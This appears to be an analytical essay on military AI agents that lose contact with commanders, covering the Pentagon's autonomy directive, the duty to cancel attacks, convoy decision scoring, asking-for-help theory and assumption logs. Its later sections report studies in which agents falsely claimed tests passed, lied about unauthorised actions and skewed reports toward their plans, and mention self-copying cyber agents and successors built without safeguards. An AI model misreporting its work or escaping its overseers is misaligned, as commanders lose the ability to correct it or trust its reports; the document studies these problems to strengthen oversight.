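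The directive doesn't cover planning agents either. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that it leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They reject the presumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person makes the final decision. Suppose a planning agent has an old report that a building is a barracks, assumes it still is and puts the building on a target list. An operator then selects the building, and a semi-autonomous weapon attacks it. The operator formally chose the target, but the outcome depended on an assumption that the operator never saw.

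These exclusions matter because language-model agents mostly do the kinds of work they cover. In April, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in autonomous weapon systems.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The directive should have changed by now. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The memorandum also requires a review every year, whereas the 2012 directive only had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years.

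No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a new version would require when a link fails. Vincent's 2 December report on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention a revised directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the report is about another subject. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which could contain the relevant rules.

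The memorandum does not address lost links, but two of its requirements conflict when a link fails. Military AI must be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor it and take corrective action as needed. It must also be robust, meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions. Nobody at headquarters can monitor or correct an agent whose link is jammed, so the agent should stop if controllability takes priority and carry on if robustness does. The Pentagon could reconcile the two requirements by counting limits set before the mission as control, but the memorandum's definition does not clearly cover such limits.

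A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians, and that an incident in an allied country could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights there. That gives an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a badly tested weapon. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, what safeguards would protect civilians in host countries, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He did not ask about lost links, although an enemy could easily cut off the operator by jamming before staging an incident.

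The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further operator input. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official, responding to concerns about the policy, said a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. That is wrong, or at best very loose. The official also said, more accurately, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command.

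There are still good reasons to revise the directive. The White House complains that earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI while competitors pressed ahead. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring much more software under the policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would keep the existing definitions but update them.

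Congress is moving in the same direction as CSIS. A House subcommittee wants controls on AI that influences the use of force, including systems for operational planning and target development (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). Wider coverage would probably catch the barracks assumption above, but it would do little for a weapon on a jammed link unless someone also restored the 2012 sentence or wrote a better one.

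### The duty to call off an attack

The law of armed conflict applies whether or not an agent counts as a weapon. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

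The United States has signed but never ratified the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting this body of law, considers the duty to cancel or suspend part of customary law. Customary law also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

The duty is hard to apply to a weapon that nobody can reach. Suppose a drone is flying towards a lorry that its operator identified as an ammunition carrier. The link fails, and then the drone's camera picks up children climbing out of the back. One could argue that nothing has "become apparent" to anybody, because the operator can't see the picture. That reading would give attackers fewer duties when they could see less, and so reward armies for building weapons that don't send back what they detect.

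When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to call off an attack extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. An operator who has lost the link to a drone has no practical possibility of stopping it, so on the British reading, failing to stop it is not unlawful. The legal question then becomes whether it was lawful to launch the drone.

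### Whether judgement before launch is enough

Some argue that human judgement before launch can satisfy Article 57, and they compare autonomous weapons with older ones. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the law has never banned artillery for that reason. The gunner checks the target, considers who is nearby and fires only if the attack should still be lawful when the shell lands. A commander can do the same for an autonomous weapon by restricting its targets, area and time. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on these weapons, the United States similarly argued that what matters is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions, which manual control does not guarantee. A drone may even do better than a shell, since its software could break off the attack when it detects children.

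The Red Cross accepts much less. It holds that people must make the judgements the law requires, and that they can't do so properly when they don't know what a weapon will strike, or where or when. In 2021 it called for new treaty rules to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use them, mainly by confining them to places without civilians. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. A weapon that kept attacking after losing its link would not meet that last requirement. These are proposals for new law, though the Red Cross argues that existing law already requires some limits of this kind.

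The artillery comparison is strongest when little time passes between the judgement and the strike. Suppose there is a 4% chance each hour that civilians enter the target area. The chance that they arrive after launch is less than 0.1% for a shell that flies for one minute and about 22% for a drone that searches for six hours. Even if the commander judges both launches equally carefully, that judgement is a much less reliable guide to the scene when the drone attacks.

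So a commander's judgement before launch can plausibly satisfy the duty if the weapon has a narrow task and a short time limit, and breaks off when it detects that the facts behind the judgement have changed. This argument fails in situations the commander did not consider. If the commander never considered whether ambulances might use the valley road, the weapon has no judgement about them to carry out, and if it attacks anyway, the attack rests on the weapon's own assumption instead of the commander's judgement.

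### Gaps that points cannot settle

The duty to call off attacks doesn't apply to the convoy, because driving a truck through a village is not an attack. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including moving supplies. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Trucks loaded with ammunition are a lawful target, and an enemy attack on them in the village may kill residents.

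Whether the agent may weigh the village rule against the deadline therefore depends on the commander's reason for it:

| Reason for the village rule | May the agent weigh it against the deadline? |
|---|---|
| Trucks would draw attacks onto the villagers | No |
| Both sides have agreed to keep military traffic out | No |
| The road is mined | Only if an explosion would not endanger villagers |
| Trucks would get stuck in traffic | Yes |

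Suppose the agent estimates a 0.8 chance that the deadline comes first. With the convoy's usual scores, the village road is worth 80 points and the detour 48. If the rule is only about traffic, the agent can take the village road for the extra 32 points, as long as its orders let it choose. But it must take the detour, regardless of the scores, if the rule protects civilians from attack.

Weighing is excluded here even though the law itself involves it. Commanders have to judge what is feasible and whether civilian harm would be excessive, but the law gives those judgements to people and restricts what they may weigh. The agent's points cover late ammunition and lost trucks, which is a different comparison from the legal one. Keeping out of the village is also still feasible at 04:00, because the trucks can take the detour and arrive two hours late.

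A very large penalty for entering the village would not be equivalent to a ban, because an agent that is confident enough will break the rule under any finite penalty. Suppose the staff score a wrong decision to enter at −1,000 instead of 0, and the agent has misread its orders and is 95% sure that the deadline comes first. The village road is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 points and the detour 42, so the convoy enters the village. Ordinary software outside the model should remove the village road from the list of options before the agent compares any scores.

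Removing an option can make an answer from the commander more valuable. If there is a 0.8 chance that the deadline comes first, a perfect answer is normally worth 16 points. If the agent may not enter without an answer, it has to take the detour, which scores 48 points. Getting an answer raises the average to 96, because it might show that the rule is about traffic and open the road. The answer is then worth 48 points, three times as much as before. Staff with little time before a mission should ask about these rules early.

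The convoy agent should assume that the rule to keep out of the village protects civilians until the commander or a reliable document shows otherwise. This assumption should apply only to instructions that can plausibly be read as protecting civilians or restricting the use of force, because an agent that treated every unexplained instruction as absolute would be useless. Few instructions can be read that way, and a rule to keep 50 metres between trucks usually can't. The staff can also label each rule with a word or two before departure.

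A label can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. For example, if the staff have marked the village rule as "traffic" but the lead truck's camera shows families sheltering along the road, the agent should stop comparing points and keep the trucks out of the village.

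## When acting on an unapproved assumption cannot be avoided

Suppose the staff wrote no fallback assumption for a blocked road, and the enemy is jamming the link when the convoy reaches the blockage. The agent has to decide by itself what to do next. One can argue that any agent used often enough will end up in this position:

1. Orders are never complete.
2. Some gaps affect what the agent should do next.
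3. Sometimes no answer can arrive before the choice closes.
4. Sometimes no fallback assumption covers the gap.
5. Every course left to the agent, including stopping, rests on some assumption about the gap.
6. So an agent will sometimes have to act on an assumption that nobody approved.

The conclusion holds only if the link is down and the fallback is missing for the same gap. Suppose an important gap appears on 20% of missions, the link is down for half of those, and fallbacks cover three quarters of the gaps. The agent then has neither a link nor a fallback on 2.5% of missions, which gives a 92% chance of this happening at least once in 100 missions. The real figure could well be higher, because the enemy tends to jam communications and upset plans in the same places.

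### Which premises hold

Orders are incomplete, and some of the gaps matter, but an agent can often still get an answer in time. It can keep its choice open by driving a stretch of road that suits either answer, or it can go back to a ridge where the link worked. It should rule out such steps before it concludes that no answer can arrive in time.

A commander can make the claim about fallbacks false by telling the agent to halt if nothing else applies. That instruction covers every gap the agent notices, so the agent always has permission to do something. It also makes the commander responsible for the halt, but it doesn't make halting a good decision. The commander approved the halt without picturing the situation, and may not have wanted a convoy to stop under artillery fire.

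Not every course rests on an assumption about the gap. If a third road scored 85 whichever requirement came first, the convoy could take it without assuming anything about the commander's priority. An agent can also choose the course that would be least bad if it turned out to be wrong, which doesn't require believing either answer. The agent still has to assume that its list of possible answers is complete and its scores are about right, but the staff can approve both assumptions before the mission.

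A narrower conclusion still holds. Sometimes every available course would be a serious mistake under some plausible answer, and the agent has to take one without knowing which answer is true. The convoy is in that position, because the detour is 60 points worse than the village road if the deadline comes first.

### Stopping is also a choice

Stopping to wait for an answer can also rely on an unapproved assumption. An agent that keeps a truck parked in a depot assumes almost nothing, because an hour's delay changes little. But an aircraft short of fuel can only circle briefly before it has to land somewhere or crash. An agent that halts a convoy where the enemy can see it is assuming that an answer will come before the convoy is shelled.

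Suppose the jamming lasts until 06:00 and the commander then answers immediately. The two-hour halt has lost the convoy 36 points. If the answer is that the village rule comes first, the convoy takes the detour and scores 80 − 36 = 44, before subtracting anything for the harm of arriving at 10:00. If the answer is that the deadline comes first, the convoy takes the village road and arrives at 07:20. If that arrival would be worth 50 points without the halt, the convoy scores 50 − 36 = 14. Leaving by the detour at 04:00 would have scored 80 under the first answer and 40 under the second, so it beats the halt in both cases.

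San Francisco had a civilian version of this problem in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that cars stopped in place and that Waymo did not explain why they stayed stuck for so long.

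Stopping to check may have been reasonable for any one car, but the outage led the whole fleet to ask the same question and overloaded the people answering. A destroyed bridge could likewise lead a dozen convoys to ask the same question at once. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively, which works much like a fallback assumption. During the outage, it also told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A planned stop in a suitable place does less harm than a stop wherever doubt arises.

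What stopping means for a cyber agent is unclear. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command chose a company's bid for the programme on 8 October. The public description calls for a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no outside connection. In one example from the public slides, the software reaches a laptop, finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself for them.

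Suppose copies of such an agent control half a network when one of them meets a situation its orders don't cover. If that copy halts, the others may carry on, because telling them to stop could reveal them all. If they all halt, the defenders have time to find and study them, and any machine they have disabled stays disabled. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command ECHOTRIBBLE AI Agents* (2026) summarises a harder case that Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, gave The Intercept. An adversary might run its operations through an American water utility, and the agent might take the utility down on its way to the target. Once inside the utility's systems, the agent could do damage by carrying on or by stopping halfway.

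Military officials have promised to keep people in charge of such decisions. In TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, Army Cyber Command says humans remain responsible for decisions involving risk. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command has ruled out fully autonomous deployment. An agent in an isolated network can't ask anyone to decide, so officials can keep these promises there only if people decide before launch which risks the agent may take.

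### Whether an agent should always halt when unsure

A rule that the agent always halts when unsure has several advantages. A commander can approve it in one sentence, testers can check it, and neighbouring units know what to expect. Pentagon policy also already requires something close to this of a weapon that reaches the limits of its engagement and cannot get operator input.

For everything else, the drawbacks of halting when unsure are too great. The rule would have stopped the convoy for two hours even though the detour was better under either answer, and it lets an enemy stop any agent by jamming it at the right moment. It also doesn't help with gaps the agent fails to notice, because an agent that confidently misreads its orders won't halt.

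The staff could instead decide in advance how the convoy should halt at each stage of the mission. Before the ridge, the convoy might park under trees. Beyond the ridge, where the enemy can see the road, it might keep moving to the next covered position.

### The least bad road

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a rule for choosing between courses of action without using probabilities. A course's regret under a given answer is the difference between its score and the best score any course gets under that answer. The agent finds each course's largest regret across the possible answers, then picks the course whose largest regret is smallest.

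| Course | Score if the village rule comes first | Score if the deadline comes first | Regret if the village rule comes first | Regret if the deadline comes first | Largest regret | Expected score at 0.6 for the village rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 80 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| Village road | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Halt until 06:00 | 44 | 14 | 36 | 86 | 86 | 32 |

Minimax regret and expected value both lead to the detour. If the probability that the village rule comes first were below 0.43, the village road would have the higher expected value, but the detour would still minimise the largest regret. At a probability of 0.2, an agent using minimax regret would take the detour and score 32 points less on average than it would on the village road.

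In exchange, minimax regret protects the agent from its own misreadings. If the agent estimates 0.2 when the evidence supports 0.6, following its estimate takes it through the village for an average of 40 points, 24 fewer than the detour. If the true figure must be one or the other, the agent should follow its estimate only when the chance that the estimate is right exceeds 24/(24 + 32), or 43%. A unit that has tested the agent's confidence in exercises can judge whether it meets that standard. Without such tests, minimax regret is the better choice for a road that may be mined.

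Minimax regret doesn't always favor the cautious option, though. If a late delivery would lose the ridge and the detour scored −60 when the deadline took priority, the detour's largest regret would be 160, and the convoy would go through the village under this rule.

Another weakness of the rule is that adding an option nobody would take can change the choice between the others. Suppose the agent adds a high-speed dash through the village, worth 130 if the deadline comes first and −50 if it doesn't. The detour's largest regret rises from 60 to 90 while the village road's stays at 80, so the agent now prefers the village road to the detour, even though it won't take the dash and neither road has changed. Choosing by expected score avoids this problem.

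The staff should therefore fix the list of options in advance. If software has already removed the routes through the village because the rule may protect civilians, the detour is better than halting under either answer, so the agent has nothing left to weigh.

Choosing at random could reduce the largest expected regret further. If the convoy took the detour with probability 4/7 and the village road with probability 3/7, the expected regret would be about 34 under either answer. The convoy would also be harder to ambush, but few commanders would accept a three-in-seven chance of sending trucks down a road that might be mined.

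### Smaller and reversible steps

The agent also decides how much to do before it hears back. If it expects its link to return, it should first do the work that will be needed whatever the answer is. In the tests by Gulati and colleagues, the later an agent received the missing information, the more of its earlier actions were absent from a run with complete instructions. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the measure overstates how much work was wasted.

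Reversible steps are harder to identify than they look, because the staff have to consider what happens to people as well as machines. The ECHOTRIBBLE documents that Biddle obtained allow for disabling a target temporarily. An agent unsure whether it has found the right server would do better to choose this over deletion, since someone can switch the server back on. But if the server runs a hospital's records, a patient may die while it is off.

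An agent can also limit what it infers from its assumption. If the convoy agent assumes that the village rule comes first, it should use that assumption only to choose its road. It may take the detour, but it shouldn't conclude that punctuality no longer matters and stop to rest the batteries.

### How often a learning agent has to ask

These steps reduce the harm from a wrong guess. Whether an agent could learn to manage safely with few questions is a separate matter, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse it mathematically. In each of *T* rounds, their agent meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. A catastrophe is any mistake that nobody can repair. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding one in round *t*, given that none has happened yet, then

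P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly. An agent with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without one.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as *T* grows. Catastrophe then becomes almost certain for the agent in the worst case, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

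The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. If it asks too few questions, it has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes enough of them for the risks to add up.

The result relies on several assumptions. The mentor follows a fixed policy, and the agent learns only by asking, because it never observes how risky an action was. What the mentor does in one situation must also be nearly as safe in a similar one:

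|μₜ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x′*‖

Here *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between two situations, and *L* is a constant. The result holds even though this assumption helps the agent.

The paper's second main result is that an agent can bring both its regret and its rate of asking towards zero if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Gulati and colleagues leave this out when they summarise the paper as proving that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe. A class is simple enough if its Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of complexity, is finite. A finite VC dimension, another standard measure, is also enough if the situations are sufficiently spread out. The agent follows a policy it has learned, asks now and then at random, and always asks when a situation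 is unlike those it has asked about before.

The guaranteed improvement is very slow. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the rate of asking falls roughly as *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds when *n* is 1, and about four trillion times as many when *n* is 10. A real agent might do much better than the bound.

Neither result protects an agent that cannot reach its mentor. The successful method depends on asking in unfamiliar situations and has no substitute for the answer. Plaut and colleagues want high-stakes applications to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and write that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." An unreachable mentor is no more useful than a missing one when the agent must choose, so this is a serious argument against sending an agent out of contact where its mistakes would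 be irreparable.

The negative result is not conclusive for a convoy, because it concerns the worst case over a long run and a convoy may face only a few such choices. The agent in the model also starts with no knowledge, whereas the convoy agent has a map, orders and training. A unit can ask the commander thousands of questions in exercises, then use the agent out of contact only in situations similar to the ones those questions covered.

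That would require the agent to recognise an unfamiliar situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to agents that must also perform well at a task. They acknowledge that their method needs a perfect measure of how different two situations are, which remains a major open problem. They also note that a mentor may be unavailable, and leave cautious learning without one to future work.

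Software on board might stand in for the commander. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor policy, which can redirect it or shut it down. The safety guarantee holds only if the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, and a mentor has to start from whatever situation the agent has created. A mentor that takes over after the trucks have entered a minefield can't make them safe. The paper also warns that an agent might create a successor that lacks these safeguards and that the mentor may be unable to stop. This is a particular concern for cyber agents that copy themselves.

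### Not asked, not told and not noticed

An agent that acts without approval doesn't have to act silently, though people use "silent" for several different failures: not asking the commander, not telling the commander what it assumed, or not noticing that it was making an assumption.

A lost link can force an agent to act without asking, or at least without getting an answer, but it only delays the agent's report. The agent can record its assumption immediately and report it when the link returns. Jamming and radio silence don't explain why an agent failed to notice that its orders conflict. If a commander learns afterwards that the convoy drove through the village and the agent never noticed the conflict, the fault is in the agent or its testing.

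Song and colleagues found that when a user's requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller ones, generally explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The study used everyday tasks and a simulated user who could reply, so a unit would need to check whether its own agent behaves the same way with military orders and no communications link.

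An agent that survives to reconnect is therefore rarely forced to fill gaps silently, but some designs make this likely anyway. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's report, ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would report back as little as possible and in effect destroy themselves when finished. There are good reasons for this in an enemy's network. But unless an agent sends its log before deleting itself, its commander may never learn what it assumed, and the design would be a cause of that as well as the communications link.

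### The assumption log

An assumption log records each gap the agent filled, what it assumed and what it did. For the convoy, with no fallback and the link jammed, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 04:00, at the blockage on the direct road |
| Gap | The orders do not rank the 06:00 deadline and the village rule, or give the reason for the rule |
| Attempt to ask | One call at 04:00, no receipt; no routine broadcast from headquarters since 03:40 |
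| Fallbacks checked | None covers a blocked road |
| Courses compared | Detour, village road, halt until the link returns |
| Assumption | The village rule comes first (not approved) |
| Basis | Detour has the smallest largest regret (60) and the highest expected score (64, at 0.6 for the village rule) |
| Action | Leave by the detour at 04:00, arriving at 08:00 |
| Last chance to change | Turn round by 04:20 to reach the battalion by 06:00 |
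| Later decisions that depend on this | None yet |
| Question for the commander | Which comes first, and why must the convoy avoid the village? |

The agent should write the entry before it sets off, so that it can't adjust the reasons to suit the outcome. The entry has a field for later decisions because they can depend on the first assumption. If the agent later tells an escort to meet it on the detour, it should record that decision there, so that a commander who corrects the assumption can see what else has to change.

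When the link returns, it may last only a few seconds, so the first message should give the convoy's position, the road it has taken, the assumption, and the latest time the commander can change it. The full log can follow. If the orders impose radio silence, the agent may not transmit just because the jamming has ended. After receiving the message, the commander may accept the assumption for the rest of the journey, but the record should still show that the agent made the earlier choice without approval.

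### Whether the log shows the real reasons

One objection to this approach is that a language model writes the log, which may not reflect what the model did or why. The evidence for this is fairly strong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic records of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Another model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the record.

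Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The errors are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching couldn't settle, and found support in the record for only 36. The share for all claims could be quite different.

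When an agent departed from its stated plan, its report also tended to shift towards the plan and away from what the agent had done. Larger departures tended to come with larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to match what they had done. A log of unapproved assumptions mostly records departures from the plan, so it would be least reliable where the commander needs it most. The study covered only coding agents, most of them in Claude Code, and couldn't determine why the shift occurs.

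Telling the agent to be careful may make its reports less honest. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested the reports that agents wrote after taking unauthorised actions, and found that a general reminder to check the report against the actions they had executed increased the number of lies.

A log can also record the facts accurately but give the wrong reasons for an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines three failures in which an agent moved into a wall. When researchers later questioned the model about the same situations, it correctly reported each time that the chosen direction was blocked. The paper notes that such reports may also draw on information the model didn't use in the original decision. The convoy agent might similarly cite the village rule when it had chosen the detour because that road came first on its list.

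The scaffolding, not the model, should record times, positions, calls attempted, messages received, the options on the list, their scores, and anything else it can. Only the assumption and the reasons need to come from the model, and the log should mark them as the model's own account. If ordinary software calculates the regrets and selects the road, the scaffolding can also record the basis for the choice, though the model may still have misread the order before the calculation began.

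The staff can test a stated reason by running the agent again in simulation with that reason removed. If the log gives the village rule as the reason for the detour, they can delete the rule from the orders and repeat the run several times. If the agent still takes the detour every time, it probably had another reason. Even when the stated reason fails this test, the commander knows from the automatic record which road the trucks took and that the orders had left the choice open. That is enough to redirect the convoy and write a fallback assumption for the next one.
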